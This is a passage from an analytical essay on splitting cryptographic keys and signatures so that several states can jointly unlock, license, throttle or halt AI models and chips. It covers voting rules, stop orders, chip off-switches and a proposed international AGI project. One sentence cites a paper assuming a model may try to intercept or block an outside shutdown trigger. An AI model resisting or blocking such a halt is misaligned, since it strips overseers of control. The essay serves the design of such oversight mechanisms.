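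Members also disclose their shares for the slot, and the verifier checks them against commitments recorded when the members created the slot. If there are enough valid signatures and matching shares, the verifier accepts the action and marks the slot as used. The disclosed shares do not work for any other slot.

A thief who stole enough signing keys to satisfy a multisignature would still lack the shares, unless the members whose keys were stolen had all approved something in a slot that the verifier had not yet marked as used. The thief could then reuse their disclosed shares for a different action. Porechna advises freezing such slots as soon as anyone discovers a theft.

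The extra protection also depends on where members keep their secrets. Standard HSMs can hold the signing keys but not the shares, so a state must protect the shares some other way. If it keeps both on one badly protected computer, a thief who breaks in gets both. Porechna's security proof covers a simple quota, so weighted or hierarchical rules would need further analysis.

Creating 10,000 slots for 20 members requires each member to send only about 12 megabytes, so storage isn't an obstacle. But all verifiers must share one up-to-date record of which slots have been used. That is feasible for a single vault holding a model's file key, and much harder for thousands of chips in the data centres of rival states.

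### Choosing between the methods

| | Rebuilding the key | Threshold signing or decryption | Multisignature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can express | Any monotone rule, though some need very many shares | The same rules in principle; FROST as specified covers only a simple quota | Any rule that the verifier's program can check, with exact weights |
| Who must be trusted | Everyone and every machine that sees the key | Members, not to pool their shares; for signatures, also the verifier | The verifier and whoever can change its rule or software |
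| What remains after one use | The whole key, usable for anything | A signature on one message, or the key to one file | Separate signatures on one message |

Threshold decryption seems the best choice for locked model weights. A multisignature would require one device to hold the file key for as long as the model stayed locked, and every state would have to trust that device. With release orders and chip licences, a device has to check the authorisation anyway. A multisignature is simpler for these and reproduces the treaty's voting weights exactly, provided that no member can change the device's rule or software alone.

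## Which voting rules cannot be expressed with key shares?

Members that vote no, abstain or stay away all withhold their shares, so a key cannot match a voting rule that treats them differently.

Many bodies decide by a majority of votes cast, meaning more votes for than against, with abstentions ignored. Key shares cannot express this rule. Suppose nine members each hold one share and submit it only to vote yes. If three vote yes, two vote no and four abstain, the proposal passes. If the same three vote yes and the other six vote no, it fails. If those three shares recover the key, three members can use it even when six oppose the proposal, and if they don't, the key stays locked even when the proposal passes. Longer shares or a different matrix would not help, because the three members would still submit the same shares in both cases.

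If each member holds one share, the drafters can only choose which error to accept. A quota of five never lets a losing side use the key, since five yes votes leave at most four against. But it also keeps any winning side with fewer than five votes from using the key. A quota of four would let four members use the key even when the other five vote against them.

The EU Council's double majority avoids the problem because it counts support as a fraction of all 27 states and their whole population, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

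### Abstaining by handing over a share

Voting theorists neglected abstention for decades, because a simple game gives each player only two options. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, point out that scholars even described the US legislature and the UN Security Council as though members could not abstain. In 1997 the two had proposed the ternary voting game, which gives a result for every way of dividing the voters into yes, abstain and no. Freixas and Zwicker (2003), in *Weighted voting, abstention, and multiple levels of approval*, study rules with more than three options.

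A ternary game also suggests a way to encode a majority of votes cast. The dealer gives each of the nine members two shares and sets the quota at ten. A member hands over both shares to vote yes, one to abstain and none to vote no.

| Yes | No | Abstain | Result under the treaty | Shares handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Passes | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | Fails | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | Passes | 10 |
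| 4 | 4 | 1 | Fails | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | Passes | 10 |

If everyone abstained, nine shares would arrive. Each yes vote adds one share and each no vote subtracts one, so the total reaches ten exactly when yes votes outnumber no votes.

The method works for any three-option rule under which a member never hurts a proposal by switching from no to abstention, or from abstention to yes. The dealer treats each member as two holders, and the resulting rule for all the holders is monotone, so a secret sharing scheme exists for it.

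But under this scheme a member must act to abstain, because one that stays away counts as voting no. In *Response to Braham and Steffen*, Machover distinguishes a voter who declares "I abstain" from one who stays away. Machover quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wanted a third list for neutral votes, partly because people who don't vote can escape public judgement. A government may abstain to keep its distance from a decision, and might not want to hand over a share that helps to carry it out.

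### Vetoes that require an objection

The UN Charter requires nine votes in the Security Council, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting against it, though the wording seems to require all five to vote yes. Sievers and Daws (2020), on the website that updates their book *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, trace the practice to April 1946, when the Council adopted a resolution about Spain despite a Soviet abstention. The International Court of Justice endorsed this reading in 1971.

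Two later resolutions passed with little or no support from the permanent members. In December 1973 the Council adopted resolution 344 with the votes of the ten elected members alone. France, the Soviet Union, the UK and the US abstained, and China did not take part. In January 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504, on aid to Syria, with the votes of France and the ten elected members, while the other four permanent members abstained.

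The key described earlier, in which each permanent member holds one mandatory share, would have blocked both resolutions. The dealer can allow for abstentions by splitting the key into six parts. Each permanent member holds one part and hands it over unless that member objects. Any nine of the 15 members can recover the sixth part from shares that they hand over only to vote yes. For resolution 2504, the four abstaining members would have supplied only their mandatory parts. For resolution 344, China would still have had to supply its part, even though it did not participate in the vote.

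Similar non-objection shares would work for the International Seabed Authority, whose council can take most decisions of substance only if no chamber opposes them by a majority. Suppose 32 of the 36 members vote yes, and the other four are exporting states that make up one chamber. The decision passes if those four abstain and fails if they vote no, but the 32 supporters hand over the same shares in both cases. The dealer can give each exporter a share to hand over unless it objects, and let any two of these shares recover the chamber's part of the key. Three objections then block the decision because they leave at most one share, while exporters that abstain still hand over theirs.

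A two-thirds majority of votes cast takes three shares per member. A member hands over three to vote yes, two to abstain and none to vote no, and the quota is twice the number of members. For 36 members it is 72, which 24 yes votes against 12 just reach, as do 16 against eight with 12 abstentions. (Thirty-six abstentions would also reach it, so the dealer has to add a condition that at least one member votes yes.)

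A state has four options when voting on EU foreign policy. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*, an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a state may also abstain with a formal declaration that frees it from applying the decision. The decision fails if the states making such declarations represent at least a third of the members and at least a third of the population.

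Every state would therefore hold a mandatory part of the key, which it would hand over unless it voted no. It would also hold shares of one more part, which it would hand over if it voted yes or abstained without a declaration. Recovering that part would require shares from 19 of the 27 states, or from states with more than two-thirds of the population.

### When staying away helps

None of these keys works for a treaty that ignores absent members. Suppose three of nine members vote yes, two vote no and four stay away, so the proposal passes. If one of the absent members votes no instead, the vote is tied and the proposal fails. Staying away therefore helps the proposal more than voting no does. A key cannot reproduce this, because an absent member contributes no share, and contributing no share can never help a group more than contributing one.

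A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, can have the opposite effect. Suppose at least five of the nine members must attend. If three vote yes, one votes no and five stay away, the vote is invalid. If one of the absent members instead attends and votes no, the quorum is met and the proposal passes by three to two. So whether a no vote helps or harms a proposal depends on who else attends. Machover adds that legislatures normally count active abstainers towards the quorum.

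Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen, to whom Machover was responding, modelled each such rule as a set of ordinary yes-or-no rules, one for every possible list of members present. A dealer could copy this by splitting a separate key for each list, which for nine members means 511 keys. But three members who wanted to act could use the key for a meeting that only they attended. To prevent this, someone would have to certify who was present.

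### Shares that mean no

Cryptographers have tried to let members object by submitting a "no" share. Albrecht Beutelspacher proposed such a scheme in his 1989 paper *How to Say "No"*. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, explains the idea with a group of 50 people who each receive a "yes" share and a "no" share and submit one. Any ten yes shares can recover the secret unless 20 or more no shares are submitted with them.

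Other cryptographers later obtained the same kind of veto by modifying Shamir's scheme with tools from error-correcting codes, which recover a message even when some of the data is wrong. A toy version uses the line from the first example, 5 + 3x modulo 11, and adds a fourth member. The yes shares are 8, 0, 3 and 6, and a no share is any wrong value. Suppose member 3 objects and submits 7 instead of 3. If the other three vote yes, their values lie on one line, so the machine that collects the shares can discard the 7 as an error and find the key, 5.

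If member 4 stays away, the machine has only 8, 0 and 7. Each pair of values gives a different line, and the three lines give the keys 5, 3 and 8. The machine cannot tell from the shares which key is right, so one objection has cancelled the agreement of two members. (If the key unlocks a file, though, the machine could simply try all three.)

Members 1 and 2 can escape the objection by meeting without member 3, because their shares, 8 and 0, give the key directly. *Veto is Impossible in Secret Sharing Schemes* (Obana and Kurosawa, 1996) rules out vetoes, and a short argument shows why a veto fails when members can choose whom to meet. Suppose ten yes shares are enough when nobody objects. The dealer issued those shares before the vote, so they are the same whether 20 people object or none do. The ten holders can therefore recover the key just as they would have if nobody had objected.

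This is consistent with Schneier's description, in which the scheme works when everyone submits a share to a central computer, but nothing stops enough yes-holders from "going off in a corner" without the others. "No" shares can therefore veto a decision only if all shares must pass through one honest machine, so that holders cannot combine them elsewhere.

The dealer could give the machine a mandatory share, so that ten people could not recover the secret without it. But the veto would then work only if the machine were trustworthy, and a machine that everyone trusts to count "no" shares could just as well count ordinary ballots.

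Rules containing "not" seem easier to express in attribute-based encryption, which lets a person open a file only if their attributes satisfy a rule such as "doctor and not trainee". *A survey on Functional Encryption* (2021) describes one method, which gives every attribute a negative counterpart, so that the rule becomes "doctor and non-trainee". This works because the authority that issues the attributes knows who the trainees are. The equivalent in a vote would be a certificate that France has not objected. If France issues it, France can block a decision by staying silent, but if anyone else does, the members have to trust that party to have received every French objection.

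### Rules that change with the date or the case

Intelsat's early rules required the US votes plus another 12.5%, but according to Forethought, after 60 days without agreement the US needed only another 8.5% for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The US could then go ahead over European objections with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan. To reproduce this rule, the same four countries' key shares would have to become sufficient once the 60 days had passed.

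Adding a timekeeper as an extra key holder can solve this. The dealer splits the key a second time into two parts. Members with 68.6% of the votes (the original US share of 60.1% plus 8.5%) can recover one part, and the timekeeper releases the other after 60 days. This works because waiting longer never made an Intelsat decision harder to reach. But once the timekeeper has released its part, the members can use it on the first day of the next dispute. It would be better for the timekeeper to help sign each delayed proposal using a threshold signature.

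Permissions that expire are harder to express with key shares, because a share is a number that nobody can take back after handing it out. The device that checks approvals has to enforce the expiry date instead.

The Security Council's rule depends on the subject of the vote. Under the Charter, a member that is party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, but not from decisions on coercive measures. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and 16 of non-compliance between 1952 and 1990. Argentina complied in June 1960, when the Council voted on the transfer of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina to Israel, but compliance has been extremely rare since. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway told the Council that Russia should have abstained.

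A split key would make this duty even harder to enforce. A permanent member abstains by handing over its mandatory part, so a member that ignored the duty could block the decision by keeping that part. In a legal dispute about the vote, the other members could disregard its veto, but they could not complete the key without its part.

The dealer could instead split a copy of each permanent member's mandatory part among a panel of judges, who would use it when they found that member to be a party to the dispute. The panel could then remove any permanent member's veto, but Security Council Report notes that it is not always clear what makes a state a party to a dispute, or how a "dispute" differs from a "situation".

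A treaty might also suspend the votes of members that fall behind on their payments. Suppose decisions need 60% of 100 votes and a member with ten votes is in arrears. Without those ten, 54 of the remaining 90 votes are enough to pass a decision. The old key still requires 60 shares, so members with 54 votes could pass a decision but not use the key. The suspended member also still holds its ten shares, which it could combine with those of members holding only 50 votes to use the key without a winning vote.

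Some secret sharing schemes plan in advance for removing a member. The dealer gives the members material for several keys and later broadcasts a message that activates the next key without the removed member. Li and Poovendran found that the original definition of these schemes allowed a coalition to recover all the keys without waiting for the dealer's broadcasts, so the dealer did not control who was excluded. They added a constraint that delays this loss of control.

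Alternatively, the members can redistribute the key under a new access structure, but they would have to do so again when the debtor paid. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) studies this kind of redistribution in general form. A verifier that checks separate signatures against a written rule needs only an updated table, but someone has to record truthfully who has paid.

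### Ballots that never arrive

A verifier of that kind can count signed yes, no and abstain ballots, check a quorum and leave out suspended members. This removes part of the limit on split keys, because a no vote is now a message that the verifier can read. But the verifier can count only the ballots that reach it. A signature proves that a ballot is genuine but does not show whether other ballots exist.

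Suppose three of the nine members vote yes and six vote no. Someone who controls the connection to the verifier could deliver the three yes ballots and only two of the no ballots. Every signature would be valid and the count would be three to two, so the verifier would accept the decision. The data centre that houses a chip could do this, just as it could block a "stop" message.

The members can remove the incentive to suppress ballots by having the verifier count every missing ballot as a no. Hiding a no vote then changes nothing, and hiding an abstention only harms the proposal. For a majority of votes cast, this gives the same results as the key with two shares per member and a quota of ten. It also has the same drawback, because a state that is absent, cut off or in political turmoil counts as an opponent. Where a member's objection is a veto, that member can block a decision by sending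 no ballot.

If the treaty ignores absent members, somebody has to keep a complete record of the ballots and close it at a deadline. A single record keeper could discard a no ballot or close the record early. The members could reduce this risk by appointing ten record keepers from different states. The verifier would wait for signed closing lists from seven of them and count every valid ballot that appeared on any list. A no ballot that reached four honest keepers in time would always be counted, because any seven keepers would include at least one of those four.

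Seven dishonest keepers could still hide whatever they liked, and any four could prevent a count by refusing to sign a closing list. If the keepers came from the voting states, the coalition that wanted to act might control seven of them. An attacker could also cut an opposing state's communications until the deadline passed, so that the state would be counted as absent instead of voting no. A longer voting period makes this harder but delays every decision.

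If each keeper signed a receipt for every ballot it received, a state whose no vote had disappeared could later prove that a keeper had concealed it. But by then the members might already have decrypted the model, and proving the concealment would not reverse that.

Counting silence as a no therefore seems safer for access to a model's weights, because an absent state can add its approval later. Drafters who accept this can require a majority of all members instead of a majority of votes cast, and then one share per member is enough.

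## Can fewer members halt a model than are needed to deploy it?

When a missing share counts as a no, members can prevent a deployment by doing nothing. Suppose nine states jointly own a model and any six of them can authorise its release. If three refuse, the other six can still release it, but if four refuse, the remaining five cannot. Blocking a release therefore takes four members, two fewer than authorising one.

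The blocking number, the fewest members who can stop a decision, is *n* − *k* + 1 for any quota of *k* among *n* members. With nine members, blocking takes fewer members than acting if the quota is above five.

According to *Bounds for the diameter of the weight polytope* (2018), the blocking sets of a weighted rule also follow a weighted rule. Members keep the same weights, and a set can block if its combined weight is more than the total weight of all members minus the original quota. For the Security Council weights given earlier, a blocking set needs a combined weight of more than 6.

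Cryptographers call the list of all blocking sets the dual access structure. In *Secret sharing and duality*, Csirmaz (2019) defines a set of members as belonging to the dual if the remaining members cannot use the key, even acting together. Taking the dual twice gives the original access structure.

The dual of a rule with several conditions replaces each condition with its own blocking condition and swaps "and" with "or", a standard result that appears in *The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025). The EU Council passes a law with the support of either 15 of its 27 states representing 65% of the population, or 24 states. Blocking the 15-state condition takes 13 states, blocking the population condition takes states with more than 35% of the population, and blocking the 24-state condition takes four states. A blocking set therefore needs at least four states, and it must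 also have either 13 states or more than 35% of the population.

### Why blocking is not halting

Valentiner and Volić describe a simple game as a choice between a proposal and the status quo. Before deployment, the status quo is a locked model, and a blocking set can keep it locked by withholding its key shares. Once the model is running, that becomes the status quo, so withholding shares doesn't stop it.

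Suppose six of the nine states unlock a model in March. By June one of the six has changed its mind, so four states want the model stopped. They can withhold their shares to prevent the release of the next version, but the current version now runs without anyone's shares. If the treaty treats stopping as a new decision that takes six votes, the four cannot pass it. Even if a fifth state joined them, the remaining four could still block it.

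To be able to halt a model, the members can arrange before deployment to run it only on hardware that stops unless they keep renewing their approval, or on hardware that stops when it receives a signed order. Neither method can stop a copy of the weights running on an ordinary machine.

### Halting by refusing to renew

Under a renewal rule, members halt the model by withholding their next approval. If any three of the nine may halt the model, the other six must not be able to renew it, so renewal must require seven approvals. In general, with *n* members, the number needed to halt the model and the number needed to renew it add up to *n* + 1.

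If deployment takes six states, those six can start the model but need a seventh to keep it running after the first approval expires. Drafters might want this if they see the first period as a trial. Otherwise they can raise the deployment quota to seven, or set the deployment and renewal quotas both at six and accept that halting takes four. With both at six, halting still takes fewer members than deployment, without any special rule.

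A low halting threshold also makes accidental halts more likely, because a chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a missed deadline. Suppose the states renew every day, and each has an independent 1% chance of missing a renewal through staff error or a technical fault:

| Members who can halt | Members who must renew | Expected accidental halts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.3 |
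| 3 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0004 |

Giving every state a veto over continued operation would halt the model by accident every 11 or 12 days. Requiring three states to halt it would reduce accidental halts to about one every 34 years. In practice, such halts would be more frequent, because one cyberattack or broken network can affect several states at once.

The length of each approval determines how long a halt takes. If an approval lasts three months and the members turn against the model a day after renewing it, the model can run for almost three more months. In *flexHEG*, a talk on what governable AI hardware should do, Davidad suggested that chips should be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Renewing approvals every ten minutes would take 52,560 rounds a year. Governments would have to let machines sign by default,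 and an official who wanted to halt the model would have to switch off the country's signing machine.

The hardware must also limit how long one approval can last. Without a limit, seven states could sign a ten-year approval, and any three that later changed their minds would have to wait for it to expire.

### Halting by a stop signature

A stop signature uses a second key, split among the members, with a lower quota than deployment requires. Any three of the nine could sign an order to stop, and a device that recognised the matching public key would shut the model down. Failing to sign would have no effect, so a missed deadline could not cause a halt.

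Csirmaz explains that every linear secret sharing scheme has a counterpart for the dual access structure, with the same maximum share length relative to the secret. For the earlier rule "A and (B or C)", the dual is the blocking rule "A or (B and C)". If the stop key is 5, the dealer can give A the 5 and give B and C the numbers 9 and 7, which add up to 5 modulo 11. A can then stop the model alone, and B and C can stop it together. Each member needs only one number for the stop key, as for the deployment key.

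Delivering the order is harder, because the data centre can block it like any other stop message. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) assumes that the model itself may also try to intercept or block an outside trigger.

One solution is for the device to stop the model when messages stop arriving. Every hour, each of the ten record keepers who logged members' ballots could sign a statement that it had received no stop order. The device would run the model only while it received fresh statements from at least seven of them. If a stop order reached four honest keepers, at most six would still sign, and the model would stop. Cutting the connection would also stop it. This is a form of renewal, but the keepers only report whether a stop order has arrived, rather than deciding whether the model should run.

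### When three say stop and six say go

Suppose the three states that opposed a deployment sign a stop order, and the other six immediately sign an order to continue. Each order satisfies its own rule and nobody has signed both, so the device has two valid, contradictory orders.

This can happen because, among nine states, a group of six and a group of three need not overlap. If a stop order took four signatures, any group of four would share at least one state with any group of six, so the contradiction could arise only if some state signed both orders. The lowest stop quota that avoids the conflict is *n* − *k* + 1, which is also the number of states that can block a deployment. For more complicated voting rules, every group that can sign a stop order must be a blocking set of the deployment rule.

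Even then, a state may sign one order in March and the opposite order in June. Each order should therefore carry a serial number and name the order it replaces, so that nobody can revive the March order by sending it again.

If drafters still want three states to be able to stop the model, they must decide which order prevails. If the latest order prevails, the six can restart the model within minutes, so the three gain almost nothing. If a stop order always prevails, the three can keep the model off indefinitely. The model then runs only while at least seven states tolerate it, the same number a renewal rule would require.

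As a compromise, a stop order signed by three states could last 14 days. After that, any six states could restart the model by signing an order that named the stop it lifted. The three could use those 14 days to present their evidence to the others. If they persuaded one more state, only five would still favour a restart, which is too few.

The three must not be able to extend the stop by signing another order every two weeks. If each state could sign only one stop order per version of the model, the nine states could issue at most three orders, which would keep the model off for no more than 42 days. After that, the supporters would need six signatures to restart it, as they did to deploy it.

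### A signing scheme for AI chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a renewal scheme for the sealed processors that Petrie and colleagues proposed. The manufacturer would install in each device the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The processor would enforce rules about what the AI chip may do, and changing those rules would require signatures from all the approvers.

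Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, and the device would lock if the owner had not installed a new set by then. A smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current rules, so that one approver could not shut everything down during a dispute.

The extension quota determines how many approvers it takes to halt the chips. With five approvers, if any one of them can extend the rules, all five must refuse before the chips lock. If an extension takes three signatures, three refusals are enough. If it takes all five, any single approver can lock every chip once the current rules expire. Elsewhere, Aarne and Petrie suggest operating licences that any one of several major states could sign, so disabling a device would in effect require all of them to agree.

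Their main reason for making extensions easier than rule changes is that, if extensions required unanimity, one approver could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. A refusal would be especially dangerous if that approver had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it would then disable only its rivals' chips.

But if one signature is enough to extend the rules, that allows a different abuse. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after discovering a new risk. One of them could also secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that stricter rules existed.

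Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this cheating harder but hostage-taking easier. With three approvers and a majority requirement, any two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie therefore also suggest that chips report which rules they have installed, though an owner could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. They also propose keeping each approver's signing key in a sealed processor that would not sign two conflicting sets of rules for the same period, but they leave the details to further research.

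An expired device could fall back on a restrictive baseline that still allowed small computations, rather than shut down completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would make a deadlock less damaging and reduce what a hostage-taker could demand, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions. They also note that some people might welcome a veto over all operation, because AI development could then proceed only with every major party's consent. Such a veto would be more practical if it covered research chips but not the chips that run essential services.

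Aarne and Petrie consider an alternative to unanimous approval in which *k* of *n* votes can change the rules and some states have more votes than others. They warn that a coalition could then write rules to slow a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. To protect itself, they write, a major state would need at least *n* − *k* votes, enough to block new rules alone, but the correct minimum is *n* − *k* + 1. For example, if a change needs six of nine votes, a state with three votes can't block it because the others have the required six, so the state needs four.

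A state that used their figure to negotiate its votes would discover the mistake only when the other states outvoted it. By then, those states could have changed the rules on every chip, including how many signatures a further change requires.

### Off-switches inside the chip

A single guarantee processor gives an attacker one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading control over thousands of small circuits inside each AI chip. Each circuit, called a security block, would do a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and would stop when its approval ran out.

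Each security block would follow these steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authorising party signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and increases its allowance.
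5. Each permitted operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the block will generate a different number next time. Cutting off incoming messages does not help either, because the allowance keeps running down.

To use a chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of its security blocks without disrupting the work they perform. According to Petrie, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

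The proposal leaves open who would authorise use, but suggests that several independent parties might have to cooperate to use the licensing key. Nine states could hold that key as a threshold key with a quota of seven, and any three could then halt the chips by refusing to sign. Because the public key is part of the circuitry, states that joined later could not add their own keys to existing chips, but the members could redistribute the shares of the threshold key to include them without changing the public key.

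Losing the licensing key would permanently disable every chip that depended on it. Petrie recommends backups in several countries and different keys for different batches of chips. A broken network could also stop the chips by preventing them from receiving new licences. Licences should therefore last long enough, perhaps several days, for members to restore contact or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. However, longer licences would also delay a deliberate halt, because chips could keep running until their licences expired.

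Petrie presents a paper design, with estimates of its size and an analysis of possible attacks, but no working chip. Ansari cites estimates that hardware of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of the world's chips include it. Ansari also found that nobody had worked out in detail how several governments would share the power to disable chips remotely.

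An off-switch of this kind halts everything running on a chip, so a hospital's software would stop too if it shared the chip with the targeted model. Ma and Forzani object to full shutdown for this reason and propose slowing the chip instead, by restricting how its processing cores use memory. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance on typical language-model calculations by up to 80%. The slowdown took effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is far less than a second.

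A treaty could use throttling to match the response to the number of members who support it. Three states might be able to slow a model to a fifth of its speed while the members investigated, and four might be able to stop it. The slowed model could still complete a harmful task, but it would take five times as long. Like the off-switch, the throttling mechanism does not yet exist in a physical chip.

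### Testing signed decisions after a halt

Software can already check group approvals. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built such a system for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Monitoring software halts an agent automatically when its behaviour drifts too far from an approved baseline. If the system cannot recover by itself, people with registered keys sign a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate. Their signatures work like the restart orders described above, because they are not used to order the halt.

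The test of group decisions used three signers and seven scenarios, with 1,000 events in each. The verifier correctly accepted every decision in the three scenarios where enough signers provided valid signatures. It correctly rejected every decision in the other four, because there were too few signatures, one was forged, or the same signer appeared twice.

Fernandez also submitted one valid decision 1,000 times. The verifier accepted all 1,000 copies when it checked only that the decision was recent, but accepted only the first when it also recorded the decision's unique number. If a jointly controlled model relied on the recency check alone, someone could reuse a recent restart order to undo a new halt.

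These results show that the verifier can distinguish valid approvals from invalid ones, but not that a system stops when it should. A separate experiment with a simulated language model produced 3,812 halts. The software recovered from 2,012 automatically and sent the other 1,800 for a signed decision. A programmed policy made those decisions, and under its default settings every decision was to resume.

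The tests included attacks on signatures, keys, clocks and records, but not on the mechanism that stops the agent. To test a halt, researchers would have to withhold renewal from working chips, let the owner try to keep them running, and measure how much computation the chips still completed.

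## Do the keys proposed for an international AGI project match its votes?

*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a voting rule and a split key that give power to different groups of states. The joint project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its founding members could decrypt a model only if two-thirds of them agreed. MacAskill modelled this Forethought plan on Intelsat and calls it "Intelsat for AGI".

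Five of the nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The US would own 52% of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", roughly those that agree not to train frontier models on their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes.

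Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or setting the basic values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The aim, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give allies real influence over a few decisions and let the US run the project day to day.

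MacAskill wants the split key to guard against the US taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Each founder would receive one part, and decryption would require six parts. MacAskill suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan.

The wording does not specify whether the founders would hold parts of the weights or parts of the key. Splitting the key is far more practical because each share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret, and a key is much shorter than the weights. Each founder could also keep a full copy of the encrypted weights.

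### Six founders can unlock a model after losing the vote

Suppose the UK, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany want to release a model's weights and the US refuses. If the eight smaller founders have equal stakes of 1.875%, these six hold 11.25% of the equity. They need two-thirds to win the vote and the US has 52%, so they would lose even if every other country joined them. But their six key shares are enough to decrypt the model.

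The US can veto every major decision in a vote, but any six of the nine founders can decrypt, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the US. To block decryption, the US would need three other founders to refuse as well.

The US could still stop the six if it kept the only copy of the encrypted file. But the plan places half the project's data centres in other founding countries, so the six would probably have a copy.

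A US government would probably notice this during the negotiations. MacAskill argues that the US might agree to join partly because it would still control the vast majority of what happens. A key that lets six allies take the model without American consent weakens that argument.

The other founders might prefer the key as proposed. If the US seized the data centres on its territory, six of them could still decrypt the model and run it on their own chips. If the key included a US veto, they would be locked out of a model they had helped to pay for. MacAskill doesn't make this argument, and the voting rule has no exception for a US defection. Drafters who want one should write it into the treaty, so that the US knows about it before signing.

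For everyday work, the key is stricter than the vote. Internal testing isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the US could approve a week of tests by itself, but it would need five other founders to unlock the weights. If the weights then stayed unlocked, the key would no longer restrain anyone with access to the machines. If the other founders had to approve every session, they would gain a say in daily work, which the voting rules don't give them. Keeping the weights inside sealed processors would avoid both problems. The US could then sign orders for internal work by itself, but releasing the weights would still require the full coalition.

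### A key that matches the vote

The voting rule has two conditions that must both be met, so the dealer can split the key into two random parts that add up to it. The dealer shares one part in proportion to votes, so that recovering it takes two-thirds of the votes. The dealer shares the other equally among the nine founders, so that any six can recover it.

If only the founders hold votes, a simpler key enforces the same rule. The US then has 52 of the 67 percentage points of voting equity, or 77.6%, so it meets the two-thirds condition alone, and the other eight founders cannot meet it without the US. Since the US also counts as one of the six founders required, the rule becomes "the US and any five of the other eight".

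This requires one mandatory share, held by the US, and a five-of-eight scheme that splits the rest of the key among the other eight founders. Each founder still holds one number, as in the six-of-nine scheme. The 56 groups of six founders that include the US can still use the key, but the 28 that exclude the US no longer can.

This key protects the allies against the US as well as the original did, because the US still needs five of them. The allies lose only the ability to act without the US, which they never had under the voting rules. The founders could still open the model after losing any three of the other eight shares, but losing the mandatory share would make the model permanently inaccessible. The US should therefore split that share among several of its own offices.

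Neither key protects weights that someone has already copied. MacAskill would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Unless the model was trained inside sealed hardware, the contractor would handle the unencrypted weights before the founders could lock them. MacAskill's example of what the key should guard against is the US seizing the data centres just after AGI is created, but a model would probably already be running there by then.

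In its 2025 paper on Intelsat, Forethought asked whether technology could enforce members' commitments even after one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage. A split key could enforce them only for models that were still locked.

### How sales of equity change the rule

The simple key stops matching the vote if enough other countries acquire votes. Suppose other countries hold the remaining 33% of the votes and can cast them. The US and seven of the eight other founders then have 65.1%, just short of two-thirds, and the eighth brings them to 67%. So the US needs either all eight or some outside support. With only five of the eight, it needs another 5.3% from other countries.

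If companies buy the 23% instead, that equity carries no votes. The US then holds 52 of the 77 percentage points that count, or 67.5%. It meets the two-thirds condition alone and needs the other founders only to reach the count of six. The US would therefore have more voting power if private companies, American or not, bought the 23% than if countries did.

The plan doesn't settle whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. It gives voting rights to countries but not companies, which suggests that they can. But MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get.

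The table shows what a major decision requires in each case, assuming the eight smaller founders have equal stakes and unsold equity carries no votes. The last column applies the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix, which omits the founders' condition.

| Who can vote | US share of votes | Full proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 77.6% | The US and any five other founders | The US alone |
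| Founders and the 10% in good standing | 67.5% | The US and any five other founders | The US alone |
| Founders and countries that bought the 23% | 57.8% | The US and any five other founders | The US and holders of another 8% of equity |
| Founders and countries holding all the other 33% | 52% | The US and all eight other founders, or the US, at least five of them and some outside support | The US and holders of another 14.7% of equity |

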